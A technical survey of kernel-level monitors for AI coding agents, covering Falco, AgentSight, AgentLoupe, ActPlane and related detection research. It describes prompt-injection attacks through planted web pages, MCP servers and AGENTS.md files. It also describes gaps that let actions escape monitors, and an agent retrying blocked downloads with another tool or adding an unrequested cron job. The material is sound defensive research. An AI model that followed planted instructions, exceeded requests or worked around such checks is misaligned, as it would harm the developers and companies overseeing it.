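A commercial product, Sysdig AI Defense, combines the two approaches. Sysdig announced its general availability on 4 November 2026. It adds its own checks to the agent's harness, which can allow an action, block it or ask the user. It also records activity in the kernel and kills the process if a forbidden action gets past the earlier check. Companies start with alerts and turn on enforcement when ready.

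AI Defense might allow the compiled program, `./main`, to start and then kill it once the kernel record showed a write under /etc. The file could already exist by then, but killing the process could still prevent the connection to the server if AI Defense reacted quickly enough.

AI Defense also takes into account what a credential gives access to. Sysdig would treat an agent reading a key to a test environment as noise, but would treat an agent reading the key that administers production as an incident. The two reads could look identical at the kernel level, so the product needs information about what each key allows. A check based on intended purpose would have underestimated the PocketOS token, which was meant for managing web domains but could do far more.

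At launch, Sysdig's AI Defense was generally available for macOS and Windows. Falco's kernel driver works only on Linux, so Sysdig must collect the kernel record on those systems in another way, which it didn't explain in the announcement. Evidence about Falco's accuracy on Linux may therefore be of little use in judging AI Defense on a developer's Mac.

Other security companies are combining agent records with system records. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026) describes a product that links a user's request with the assistant, the MCP server and the resulting process or file.

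Sysdig says the kernel records about seven processes for every action that an agent writes in its log. The vendor calls this an "early insight" and doesn't give the number of sessions, the agents involved or the method. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* repeats the figure in almost the same words, so it provides no independent support. The number is plausible, since compiling one small program takes about six program starts. The session recorded in March had about 13 program starts per round, but it was only one session, and one process can make more than one execve call.

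Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's founder and chief technology officer, argues in the announcement that when an agent's actions don't match its report, "you have a detection". This is difficult to apply. If an agent's log normally mentions one action for every seven processes, as Sysdig's figure suggests, a process missing from the log is no reason for suspicion. The software has to predict which processes would normally follow from each logged action, and for a command like `./main`, that depends entirely on the program.

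## How well Falco's rules separate harmful from harmless agent sessions

Sysdig hasn't published how often its coding-agent rules raise false alarms, but researchers have measured this for Falco's general rules. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, many with an attack planted in them, and checked which of Falco's rules each session triggered. Every session triggered at least one, so the rules flagged all the harmful sessions but also all the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 100 per cent.

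### The recorded sessions

The agent was Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, and each session ran in a new container. The tracing program strace recorded 15 kinds of system call from the agent and every program it started. An average session produced about 3,500 of these events, and half the sessions lasted less than nine seconds. The researchers also kept the agent's transcript and the list of tools it could use.

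The attacks came through tampered MCP servers, planted files and web pages, poisoned memory files, retrieved documents and the user's own prompts. The stolen credentials and the attackers' addresses were fake.

An agent may ignore a planted attack, so King and colleagues gave nearly every attack its own test of whether it worked. For a credential theft, the test might check whether a program opened the credential file and then sent data to the fake attacker.

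| What happened in the session | Sessions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody planted an attack | 1,225 | Harmless |
| The agent never used the tampered tool or content | 1,002 | Harmless |
| The agent used it, but this kind of attack leaves no trace in the records | 66 | Harmless |
| The agent used it, but the test found no effect | 396 | Left out |
| The test found the attack's effect | 1,358 | Harmful |

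These labels depend on what the agent did, not what an attacker intended, which suits a runtime monitor. But about half of the tests check only system calls, the same evidence the detectors use. This overlap could make detectors based on system calls look better than they are.

### Why the default rules flag everything

King and colleagues rewrote Falco's default rules to work on the strace recordings instead of running Falco itself. They left out any rules that needed other information, such as cloud audit logs. The experiment therefore tests the rules but not Falco's driver, and lost events didn't affect the result.

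The table shows how often five of the rules matched.

| Rule | Harmless sessions | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| An untrusted program reads a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
| A program creates a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| An untrusted program starts a shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| A program connects to a non-standard port | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| A program connects to a reserved test address | 0% | 2.7% |

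Falco's default rules suit long-running servers, where a new shell or a hidden file is unusual. Whether or not an attack is under way, Claude Code starts a shell to run commands, writes hidden temporary files for its cache, and opens files such as /etc/passwd while loading libraries.

The rule on reserved test addresses raised no false alarms, but only because the researchers used these addresses for the fake attackers. Internet standards set these addresses aside for examples and testing. A real attacker would need an address that works, so the rule would be useless outside the laboratory.

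Some of the false alarms may also come from the rewritten rules. Ordinary programs read /etc/passwd, a list of accounts, so treating it as sensitive causes the same problem as applying Prempti's ban on reading /etc to system calls. A related Falco rule has a curated list of sensitive files that a company can customise.

King and colleagues also say the default file contains about 100 rules, far more than the 25 that came with Falco in mid-2025. Their experiment may therefore have used rules that a standard installation leaves out. They plan to release their version of the rules, which would settle this question and the previous one.

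### Counting the rules that match

A company that got three alerts from every session would soon switch off the rules that caused them. A fairer test is whether harmful sessions trigger more rules than harmless ones. King and colleagues scored each session by the number of different rules it triggered and measured how well the scores ranked the sessions.

Their measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half:

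AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ × P(the scores are equal).

A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Suppose two harmful sessions trigger 5 and 4 rules, and two harmless sessions trigger 4 and 3. Of the four possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless session, the harmful session scores higher in three and ties in the other. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875.

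Falco's rules scored the harmful session above the harmless one in about 57 of every 100 pairs, where guessing would give 50. This proportion was 0.565 when the researchers divided the sessions into five mixed groups and averaged the results, and 0.572 when they divided them into seven groups by type of attack. It ranged from 0.42 for attacks that try to persist on the machine to 0.78 for attacks that use up its resources.

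Switching off the three rules that match nearly every session would hardly change these figures, because it would lower almost every session's score by three and leave their order much the same. A company would get fewer alerts, but the number of remaining rules a session matched would still be a poor guide to whether it was harmful.

### Detectors trained on agent sessions

The system calls contain useful information, because other detectors did much better than Falco's rules on the same recordings. AdaBoost and XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees, used 57 numbers per session, such as how many programs started. TabPFN, a model pre-trained on tables of data, used the same numbers. The researchers also fine-tuned small language models to judge each session from a short summary of its system calls.

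To test the detectors on unfamiliar attacks, King and colleagues removed one of seven attack families from the training data, tested on that family, and repeated this for the other six.

| Detector, using system calls only | AUROC, familiar attacks | AUROC, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Falco's default rules | 0.565 | 0.572 |
| AdaBoost | 0.905 | 0.733 |
| XGBoost | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| TabPFN | 0.952 | 0.777 |
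| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.967 | 0.882 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.977 | 0.922 |

Falco's rules are not trained on the data, so Falco's two figures differ only because of the grouping. The trained detectors all do worse on unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that part of what they learn is specific to the attacks in their training data.

A typical harmful session looks much like a typical harmless one. In both groups, the median session started seven programs and contacted 11 outside addresses. The groups differ at the extremes. 99 per cent of harmless sessions started no more than 63 programs, while the 99 per cent cut-off for harmful sessions was 23,453. This helps explain why attacks that exhaust resources are easier to detect than a theft that reads one file.

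The best result, Llama's 0.922, probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. Its summaries included the addresses each session contacted and the names of temporary files, and the attacks used reserved test addresses. When the researchers masked these details, the same model's score fell to 0.620. A version trained on masked summaries reached 0.759. Masking also removes information that could help detect a real attack, so 0.759 may be too low. But it is close to the results for AdaBoost, XGBoost and TabPFN, which receive only counts and ratios. About 0.75 seems a safer estimate for unfamiliar attacks.

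The researchers also checked whether their labels favoured detectors that use system calls. They kept only the 239 harmful sessions whose attacks had effects visible in the transcript or tool list. On unfamiliar attacks, TabPFN and the fine-tuned language models still did better with system calls than with the transcript and tool list. On familiar attacks, AdaBoost and XGBoost did better with the transcript and tool list. The labels therefore don't seem to explain the main result, although they may have helped the simpler detectors.

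Changing the agent can cause a different kind of failure. King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions with a Mistral model in a small Python harness. The score of TabPFN, which now also used the transcript and tool list, fell to 0.662. It had relied on the number of temporary files, which was above zero in every Claude Code session but zero in 57 per cent of the new ones. Llama averaged 0.849, but only 0.605 on credential theft. The detectors had trained on every attack family in this test, so none faced an unfamiliar agent and an unfamiliar attack together.

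Training each version of the Llama detector took about 3.4 hours on one graphics processor and cost roughly $9 at the cloud prices the researchers used. AdaBoost, XGBoost, TabPFN and the Falco test together needed less than five hours of ordinary processor time. The model fees for recording all 4,047 sessions came to about $164. A company would find it harder to build and label a realistic set of attacks, and it might have to repeat that work when its developers changed agents.

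These detectors also score a session only after it has finished, so they can help an investigator but can't stop an attack in progress.

### Coding agents on customers' machines

The same confusion occurs outside the laboratory. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* counts the Windows machines on which coding agents, or programs they had started, set off the security company's rules during one week in June 2026. Among rules that block an action, those against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2 per cent of the total and those against running suspicious programs for 28.8 per cent. Among rules that only record activity, the largest groups covered avoiding detection (38.5 per cent) and communicating with an attacker's server (34.0 per cent).

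Many of the credential blocks came from a rule against decrypting credentials saved in a browser. In one case, Claude Code was controlling a browser through an add-on that decrypted browser data as part of its work. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but says the rule was right to block it.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website with a built-in Windows tool that attackers also use, and Sophos blocked the download. After about ten minutes and several more attempts, Codex switched to a second tool of the same kind, which Sophos also blocked. Security analysts usually treat such switching as a sign that a person is directing an attack.

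Sometimes even an analyst can't tell whether an agent session is harmful. Cursor tried to add a script to the folder of programs that Windows runs when a user logs in. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm what it was for.

Sophos doesn't say how many machines or sessions it covered, or how many of the blocks were mistakes, so its figures can't provide a false-positive rate. They show which rules agents set off but not how often. Sophos also used its own rules, not Falco's. Still, the cases come from real customers and support King and colleagues' explanation for Falco's false alarms.

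An agent session that isn't an attack can still break a company's policy. Claude Code probably had an innocent reason to decrypt the browser data, so an alert about it would be a false alarm to someone looking for attacks. But a company might want to forbid such decryption whatever the reason, and the alert would then be correct.

### Nine true alerts among 509

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would catch nine harmful sessions, miss one, and raise about 500 false alerts, so only about 1.8 per cent of its alerts would be true. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 85 hours.

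In general,

share of alerts that are true = (c × h) ÷ (c × h + f × (1 − h)),

where c is the share of harmful sessions caught, f is the false-positive rate, and h is the share of all sessions that are harmful. This last figure is the base rate. In the sessions that King and colleagues scored, it was 37 per cent. With that base rate, the same detector would be right in 91 per cent of its alerts. A result from a balanced test set can therefore give a very misleading idea of daily use.

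The next table applies some of the measured rates to the imaginary company. The Llama figures come from a subset of the sessions that King and colleagues recorded. Those sessions used tampered MCP servers and familiar kinds of attack, and Llama would probably do worse on new kinds of attack.

| Detector | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
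| The example above | 90% | 5% | 9 | 500 |
| Falco's default rules | 100% | 100% | 10 | 9,990 |
| Llama, normal threshold | 98.1% | 2.6% | 10 | 260 |
| Llama, stricter threshold | 82.2% | 0.9% | 8 | 88 |

A detector that caught 90 per cent of the harmful sessions would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 per cent for half of its alerts to be true. Demonstrating a rate that low, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3,300 harmless sessions without a false alarm. King and colleagues recorded 1,225 sessions with no attack planted. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of 0.24 per cent, or about 24 false alarms in the company's 10,000 sessions.

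Longer sessions are more likely to trigger false alarms, because every extra action is another chance for a rule to match. Suppose a rule wrongly flags 1 per cent of nine-second sessions. An hour of work contains 400 such periods. If false alarms occurred independently in each, the chance of at least one during the hour would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. In practice the chance would be lower, because an agent that does something once often does it again, so false alarms would cluster. But a false-alarm rate measured on very short sessions is still likely to understate the rate for longer ones.

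### Would narrower rules avoid this?

A Falco user could fairly object that server rules shouldn't be run on a coding agent. A rule against writing under /etc, for example, doesn't fire when the agent starts a shell or creates a temporary file elsewhere. If company policy forbids all such writes to /etc, every correct match is a violation, even without an attacker. Sysdig's coding-agent rules follow roughly this approach, but King and colleagues didn't test them or any other rules written for agents.

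*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) contains the closest thing to a test of how well Falco separates harmful from harmless agent sessions. Chen, Denis and colleagues wrote a narrow Falco rule that reports any change an agent makes to its own memory, instruction or configuration files. They tested it on 55 runs that contained an attack on those files and 60 ordinary runs of coding, research questions, system administration and general office tasks. They also tested several other detectors, four of which appear here with the Falco rule.

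| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks caught | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco, purpose-written rule | A change to the agent's own files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| AIDE | Any difference in those files after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Size and timing, by type of work | A write of unusual size or timing | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
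| Decision tree | Patterns in the size and timing of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

The Falco rule caught 78 per cent of the attacks but also flagged 35 per cent of the ordinary runs. This is far better than flagging everything, but at the imaginary company it would produce about 8 true alerts and 3,500 false ones. The 35 per cent figure is rough because the 60 ordinary runs were 20 tasks, each run three times.

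All 21 false alarms came from the 32 ordinary runs in which the agent made a legitimate change to its own files. The rule flagged none of the other 28 ordinary runs. It detected the changes it was written to detect, but an agent with a memory has to update that memory, often as part of normal work.

The decision tree raised only three false alarms, but it could classify only 23 of the 55 attacks, because the other 32 didn't involve a write it could measure. If those 32 count as missed, it caught 27 per cent of all the attacks.

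A narrow rule works well only if ordinary sessions almost never include the action it detects. Writes under /etc are probably rare enough for an agent that only edits a repository, but updates to the agent's memory are not. Decrypting browser data is also too common if the agent's job includes controlling a browser. A trial period like the one suggested for Prempti would show which actions are rare enough.

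Exceptions for known activity can help separate harmless sessions from harmful ones. For example, the rule in Falco's current *Default Rules* that reports new scheduled jobs leaves out any that the company has marked as known. This is practical on a server that runs the same jobs for years, but a coding agent may create a new job because its user has just asked for one, and nobody could have listed that job in advance.

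Narrow rules also miss every attack that doesn't involve the action they check for. A rule for /etc won't flag an agent that sends customer records to a stranger. Even the broader rule on non-standard ports missed 87 per cent of the harmful sessions that King and colleagues recorded. A company can add more rules, but the false alarms add up. Twenty rules that each wrongly flag a different 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions will together flag 2 per cent, or about 200 of the company's 10,000 sessions.

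The company could forbid agents to change their own memory. The 21 false alarms would then be correct reports of violations, but the agents could no longer do some of their ordinary work. A detector that allowed the wanted changes and reported the rest would have to bridge the semantic gap by distinguishing a user's preference from an attacker's instruction.

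## Matching an agent's instructions to its system calls

Suppose the company relaxes its policy and lets the coding agent add scheduled jobs only when a developer asks for one. Linux machines list such jobs in the file /etc/crontab, and a background program called cron starts them at the stated times.

On Monday, a developer asks the agent to run the project's tests every night at 2:00. The harness starts a shell, which opens /etc/crontab and adds a line. On Tuesday, a developer on another machine asks only for a parser fix. The agent fixes the parser, decides that nightly tests would catch similar bugs, and adds the same line. The two changes produce the same system calls from the same kind of process tree, but policy allows only the change that the developer requested.

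The semantic gap is complete here because only the developers' requests differ, so a rule about paths or programs would report both changes or neither. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AgentLoupe* that a write to /etc/crontab can be judged harmless or malicious only relative to the request behind it. To tell such cases apart, a monitor needs the request and a way to link it to the right system calls.

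### How AgentSight links a request to its effects

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe an open-source monitor that gets the request from the agent's traffic with its model. The agent has to send the developer's words to the model, and the model's replies contain the commands to run. AgentSight works in four steps:

1. It reads the traffic at the encryption library. Many programs pass plain text to a library function called SSL_write, which encrypts and sends it, and get decrypted replies from SSL_read. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to both functions, copies the text, and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces.
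2. It records new processes, opened files and network connections in the kernel, and discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.
3. It links the model's replies to these events using three signals: process ancestry, a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and matching arguments, such as a filename that appears in both the reply and a system call.
4. It sends the linked events to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

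On Tuesday, the model's reply would contain a command that names /etc/crontab, and a shell descended from the harness would open that file a fraction of a second later. The file name, process ancestry and timing would all link the command to the system call. The second model would then have the parser request and the new cron job in the same log, and could notice that nobody had asked for the job.

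The signals are less helpful with a compiled program like `./main`, because the model's last reply contains only the program's name. If the program runs for a minute before it opens /etc/crontab, the event also falls outside the time window. Ancestry still connects the event to the agent, but not to a particular reply.

### One staged attack

Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions that made it read /etc/passwd and send the contents to an outside server as a supposed build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

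Opening /etc/passwd would have meant little by itself, since many ordinary programs read it to look up account names. The second model's input also included the hidden instruction and the transfer to the server, neither of which Falco's rule on sensitive files checks.

The merged log was 14 times shorter, but that doesn't measure accuracy. One staged attack can't establish an error rate, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how the second model judged harmless builds. A harder test would use pairs of sessions like Monday's and Tuesday's. Their other two demonstrations were about debugging an agent that kept repeating a failing web search and a team of six agents that delayed one another by locking shared files.

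### Following a file after the agent has finished

AgentSight would record Tuesday's change to /etc/crontab but not the job that runs the tests at 2:00. Its filter discards the job's process because that process descends from cron, not from the agent.

*Agent-Warden* can follow the agent's influence through files. It gives the agent's process a mark, which spreads in four ways:

- from a process to any process it starts;
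- from a process to a file it writes;
- from a file to a process that reads it;
- from a process to its parent when the process ends.

If u is the source in one of these events and v is the recipient, the rule is

new mark of v = old mark of v OR mark of u.

The mark belongs to the file itself rather than its name, so renaming the file doesn't remove it.

In the test, a script started by an agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated script on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an application reports about itself, couldn't trace the chain past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two types of processor. Every run repeated the same prepared sequence, so the result confirms that the rules work as designed but doesn't measure how accurate the marks would be in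 everyday use.

Marks could easily spread too far. If cron read the marked crontab, it would get the mark and pass it to every job it started afterwards, including jobs an administrator had added years earlier. The fourth rule would spread marks further. If a developer displayed one of the agent's files with a small program such as `cat`, that program would get the mark and pass it to the developer's shell when it ended.

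Marks can also disappear too soon. Agent-Warden keeps them in memory, so a restart erases them, and the kernel may discard them earlier if memory runs short. A mark on Tuesday's crontab might be gone by 2:00. Even if the mark survived, Agent-Warden could report that both nightly jobs came from an agent, but not that a developer had requested only one, because it doesn't read prompts.

### A label for each request

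AgentLoupe combines the two approaches. Like AgentSight, it reads traffic at the encryption library. When it detects a new prompt, it attaches a new numbered label to the thread that sent the prompt. The label then passes to child processes, files they write, network connections, and other programs that open those files. Each kernel event already carries its label when it reaches the main program, so AgentLoupe doesn't need a time window.

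Tuesday's crontab would carry the label of the parser request. When cron opened the file and started the tests, the new process would also receive the label, so an investigator could look up what the developer had asked for.

Bao and colleagues tested two delayed attacks with Claude Code. In the first, a user asked the agent to install a scheduled job, which later opened a shell for remote control. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and traced the shell's network connection to the original request. In the second, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of project guidance for coding agents. A later session received an ordinary request and ran the planted command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file's label, using 126 log entries. It kept the two tasks separate by giving the later prompt its own label and recording a link to the older one.

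A language model then rated both traces at threat level 5 and estimated its own confidence at 0.95 and 0.90. Bao and colleagues don't report a rating for a harmless scheduled job for comparison.

The AgentLoupe paper argues that AgentSight would miss both connections, because the later processes fall outside its process tree and time window. This follows from AgentSight's design, but the paper leaves a direct comparison on such cases for future work. It also doesn't measure how often labels spread too far or get lost. AgentLoupe limits the spread with expiry times and exclusion lists, but a label still covers a whole file, and a crontab can contain jobs from many people.

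### When the wrong agent gets the blame

Some harnesses let an agent hand work to helper agents that run in the same process. If two helpers ask to run the tests within half a second of each other, each request matches both test processes on ancestry, timing and arguments. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) warns that linking events by time can attribute one agent's actions to another, which may be worse than leaving the cause unknown.

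Their monitor can link a command to a process, but only if exactly one recorded process fits within a window of up to three seconds:

link(command) = p, if p is the only process that fits; otherwise, no link.

In controlled tests, ExecWeave made no link when several processes fit. But when the correct process was missing from the record and one similar process remained, it could link to that process by mistake.

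ExecWeave's portable version checks the machine at intervals, so it can miss short processes. When it checked every 500 milliseconds, it missed all 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it still missed 12 of 30. Falco doesn't check at intervals, but it can lose events under heavy load, so a tool that used its records could also miss processes.

ExecWeave labels these links as inferred, not as proof of cause. Zheng and colleagues claim that AgentSight's three signals "definitively establish" cause, which is too strong when agents run at the same time.

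### How much the monitors slow an agent down

Zheng and colleagues give AgentSight's overhead as less than 3 per cent. It averaged 2.9 per cent across three tasks, but exceeded 3 per cent on two of them. Bao and colleagues later ran similar tasks with both AgentSight and AgentLoupe.

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
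| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The two tests gave similar averages for AgentSight but different figures for individual tasks. The first test used three runs per task and the second used five, and a model's response time varies from run to run. In the first test, the 4.9 per cent difference for writing code was only 1.1 seconds.

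AgentLoupe has a higher overhead because it also has to pass labels between processes and files. Agent-Warden added 0.2 to 3.5 per cent to the running time of an artificial workload that repeatedly started programs and handled files. For most companies, a slowdown of this size probably matters less than the information these monitors collect.

### Who can read the prompts

A monitor that reads model traffic has access to everything the developer and the agent send to the model, including source code and any secrets in it. AgentSight's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, warns that recordings can contain prompts, replies, file paths and message headers, and tells users to treat the recordings as sensitive.

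The headers need particular care because one of them carries the agent's credential for the model service. eunomia-dev's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) reports finding this header in traffic captured from Claude Code. A company's monitoring records could therefore contain copies of its credentials, even if it issues them carefully.

By default, AgentSight saves recordings in the folder where the user starts it. For a coding agent, that is often the repository, where the agent or other developers might be able to read them. A company should store recordings elsewhere and delete them after a fixed time. If the second model runs on an outside service, the prompts leave the company again for analysis.

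### The second model's verdict

The second model has to decide whether a long series of actions fits a request, which is still difficult for language models. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared three models' judgements with those of human annotators on 200 examples. The models agreed well with the annotators on checks of file reads and damage to the environment, but had difficulty judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking its actions through long logs. Monday's and Tuesday's sessions also require judging whether the agent followed its instructions.

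Giving the judge the transcript as well as the system calls helps, but not enough to make it reliable. On unfamiliar attacks, King and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.725 to 0.775 with system calls alone, and one reached 0.810 when it also had the transcript and tool list. Even at 0.810, a model would rate a harmless session as more suspicious than a harmful one in roughly one pair out of five. The log also contains the text that misled the agent, which might mislead the judge too.

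A correct verdict can also come too late, because AgentSight runs the second model in the background while the agent continues. In the staged attack, the trace already included the transfer of /etc/passwd, so the model could only report the theft after it had happened.

*Connection Escrow* can instead hold each encrypted message until a classifier has scored its plain text. In a demonstration, it let a harmless request through, then refused a request containing stolen data on the same connection. The classifier was a placeholder, and a slow language model in its place would delay every message. Holding network messages also wouldn't prevent Tuesday's change to /etc/crontab, because the shell makes that change locally.

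### Agents with their own encryption library

Older versions of Claude Code used a shared copy of the OpenSSL library, so AgentSight's standard method could read their traffic. By February 2026, Claude Code contained its own encryption library, without the function names that AgentSight needed to attach its eBPF programs. The standard method therefore captured nothing, so AgentSight's developers had to build separate support.

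Their first recordings with the new method contained routine traffic but no prompts. They suspected that Claude Code encrypted its conversations differently, then realised that nobody had sent a new message while they were recording. A company could make the opposite mistake and assume that an agent is idle when the monitor can't read its traffic.

Zheng and colleagues argue for monitoring at system boundaries because those boundaries change less often than agent software. That holds for system calls, but the encryption library came with Claude Code and changed when Anthropic rebuilt it. Connection Escrow needs two kernel programs to cover a shared OpenSSL library, a copy built into the agent, and the Go programming language's own encryption code.

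AgentSight now finds the built-in libraries of Claude Code and Node.js automatically when it starts the agent. It still can't read Cursor's traffic through eBPF, so it relies on the session files that Cursor saves locally. These files are the agent's own records of the request, which are weaker evidence than captured traffic.

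## Refusing forbidden operations in the Linux kernel

AgentLoupe could let an investigator trace Tuesday's cron job to a request about a parser, but only after the job was in /etc/crontab. A rule at an LSM hook could stop the agent from adding it, if the rule is loaded before the agent makes the system call. The kernel opens a file in about a microsecond, which leaves no time to consult a language model or a developer about each one.

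### What the kernel would need to know

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the rules that software projects already give their agents. They collected CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md instruction files from 64 popular projects, found 1,361 policies in them, and sorted the policies by the evidence needed to check whether an agent had obeyed.

| Evidence needed | Share of policies | Example |
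|---|---|---|
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use one kind of variable declaration rather than another |
| One system event | 29% | Don't push changes straight to the main branch |
| A history of several events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |
| None that the system records | 17% | Explain your reasoning before a change |

The kernel could therefore check about 45 per cent of the policies, those that depend on one event or a history of events, but most of these must first be translated into specific commands and paths. Among all the policies that leave some trace on the system, only 26 per cent included those details. The rest, including 95 per cent of the policies that need a history, assumed knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the tests, or of the current task.

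Language models sorted the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. The collection also favours new projects about AI agents. A bank's security policy would contain less advice on coding style, so the kernel could probably check more of the policy.

Errico takes a stricter view, trusting kernel checks on their own only to block actions that are always forbidden. His AARM specification separates these from actions whose acceptability depends on context. Deleting database records, for example, looks dangerous but is exactly what a user wants after asking the agent to clean up test data. Vendors therefore can't claim that a product working only in the kernel meets the specification.

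"Context" here includes both the history of events and the user's intent. The kernel can record whether the tests passed after the last edit, but no system call shows whether the user wanted the records deleted. Recent systems have shown that the kernel can handle much of the history, although Errico places both kinds of context beyond its reach.

### Running the tests before committing

ActPlane is a policy engine that loads rules into the kernel for an eBPF program to apply. Adapted to a Python project, its rule for running tests before a commit looks like this:

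```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
      since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest, then try the commit again."
```

The first line gives the label AGENT to any process that runs a program called claude, and its descendants inherit the label. The rule ends any `git commit` by a labelled process unless the test runner pytest has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file.

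Suppose the coding agent edits parser.py and runs pytest, and the tests pass. It can now commit. If it edits the code again before committing, the earlier test run no longer counts, so ActPlane kills git and gives the agent the reason in the last line. This policy would be hard to enforce with a Falco rule because Falco checks its rules against one event at a time.

The rule works even if the agent puts `git commit` inside a script, because the script's processes inherit the label. It can't check whether the tests were good, and it matches git and pytest only by name.

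ActPlane also uses labels to follow data. For example, a project might forbid sending anything from .env, a file that often holds keys, to the network. A process that reads .env gets a label, which spreads through processes and files much like Agent-Warden's marks. If a process with the label tries to connect to an outside server, the kernel can refuse the connection. ActPlane supports up to 64 labels.

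Labels accumulate and normally aren't removed. A process that has read .env therefore stays restricted even when the data it would send is unrelated to the keys.

A rule can have one of three effects:

- `block` refuses the operation at an LSM hook before it happens;
- `kill` ends the process just after the operation;
- `notify` lets the operation proceed and tells the agent which rule it broke.

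For the commit rule, `kill` is probably early enough, because the rule applies when git starts, before git saves the commit. `kill` would be too late for a message that has already left the machine.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate all 607 policies that the kernel could check. Every translation compiled after at most one retry, at about 3 cents per policy. Although ActPlane can enforce rules, 66 per cent of the resulting clauses only detect a violation and notify the agent, while 29 per cent block and 5 per cent kill.

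The agent can write rules for itself using what it has read in the repository, such as which command runs the tests. It can't remove or weaken rules loaded before it started, and Zheng and colleagues claim security guarantees only for those rules. An agent misled by hidden instructions might write no rules at all, so the company has to load the important ones before the agent starts.

Blocking also depends on how the machine is configured. ActPlane can refuse an operation in advance only if BPF is among the active Linux security modules, and its loader documentation includes a check for this. *guardscope* (2026) tested ActPlane 0.1.8 in tracepoint mode on a cloud server. ActPlane checked and allowed six actions and denied one, but eight others took effect without any check. According to *guardscope*, a kernel check could in principle cover all but one kind of action in the test, so much of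 the gap in coverage comes from which operations this version of ActPlane monitors.

A compiler can catch some unenforceable rules before anyone relies on them. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes BPFence, whose rules can also depend on earlier events. BPFence rejects any policy that would require the kernel to refuse an event it can only observe. For example, the kernel can record that pytest exited with an error, but it can't make the tests pass.

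### The test on 190 traces

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 of the translated policies. For each policy, a Codex agent wrote five traces (sequences of coding-agent steps), two that obeyed the policy and three that broke it. One violation used an ordinary tool call, another ran inside a script, and the third came from a file with a harmless-looking command. Qwen3.6-27B then took over and could make up to five more tool calls in response to feedback from ActPlane or another method.

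| Method | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant traces handled wrongly, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns match each tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which follows data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of the violations, and the three tool-call methods detected between 34 and 40 per cent. All four did about equally well on violations in an ordinary tool call. The tool-call methods caught almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking command, for the same reason that Prempti can't check what `./main` does after it starts.

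ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 compliant traces, or 24 per cent, usually because the translated rule was too broad. The traces included harmless actions chosen to resemble violations, so the rate in ordinary work might be lower. Other rules were too narrow and missed violations. The translating model revised those rules after being shown its mistakes, and ActPlane then handled 26 of the 28 missed cases. The retest used the same traces, so it doesn't show how well the revised rules would handle new violations.

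ActPlane detected 88 violations with explanations and 86 without. The test counted the outcome as correct for 86 of the 88 violations detected with explanations, but for only 27 of the 86 detected without them. A bare "operation not permitted" could mean a broken file permission, a missing package or a forbidden action, and the agent has to guess which.

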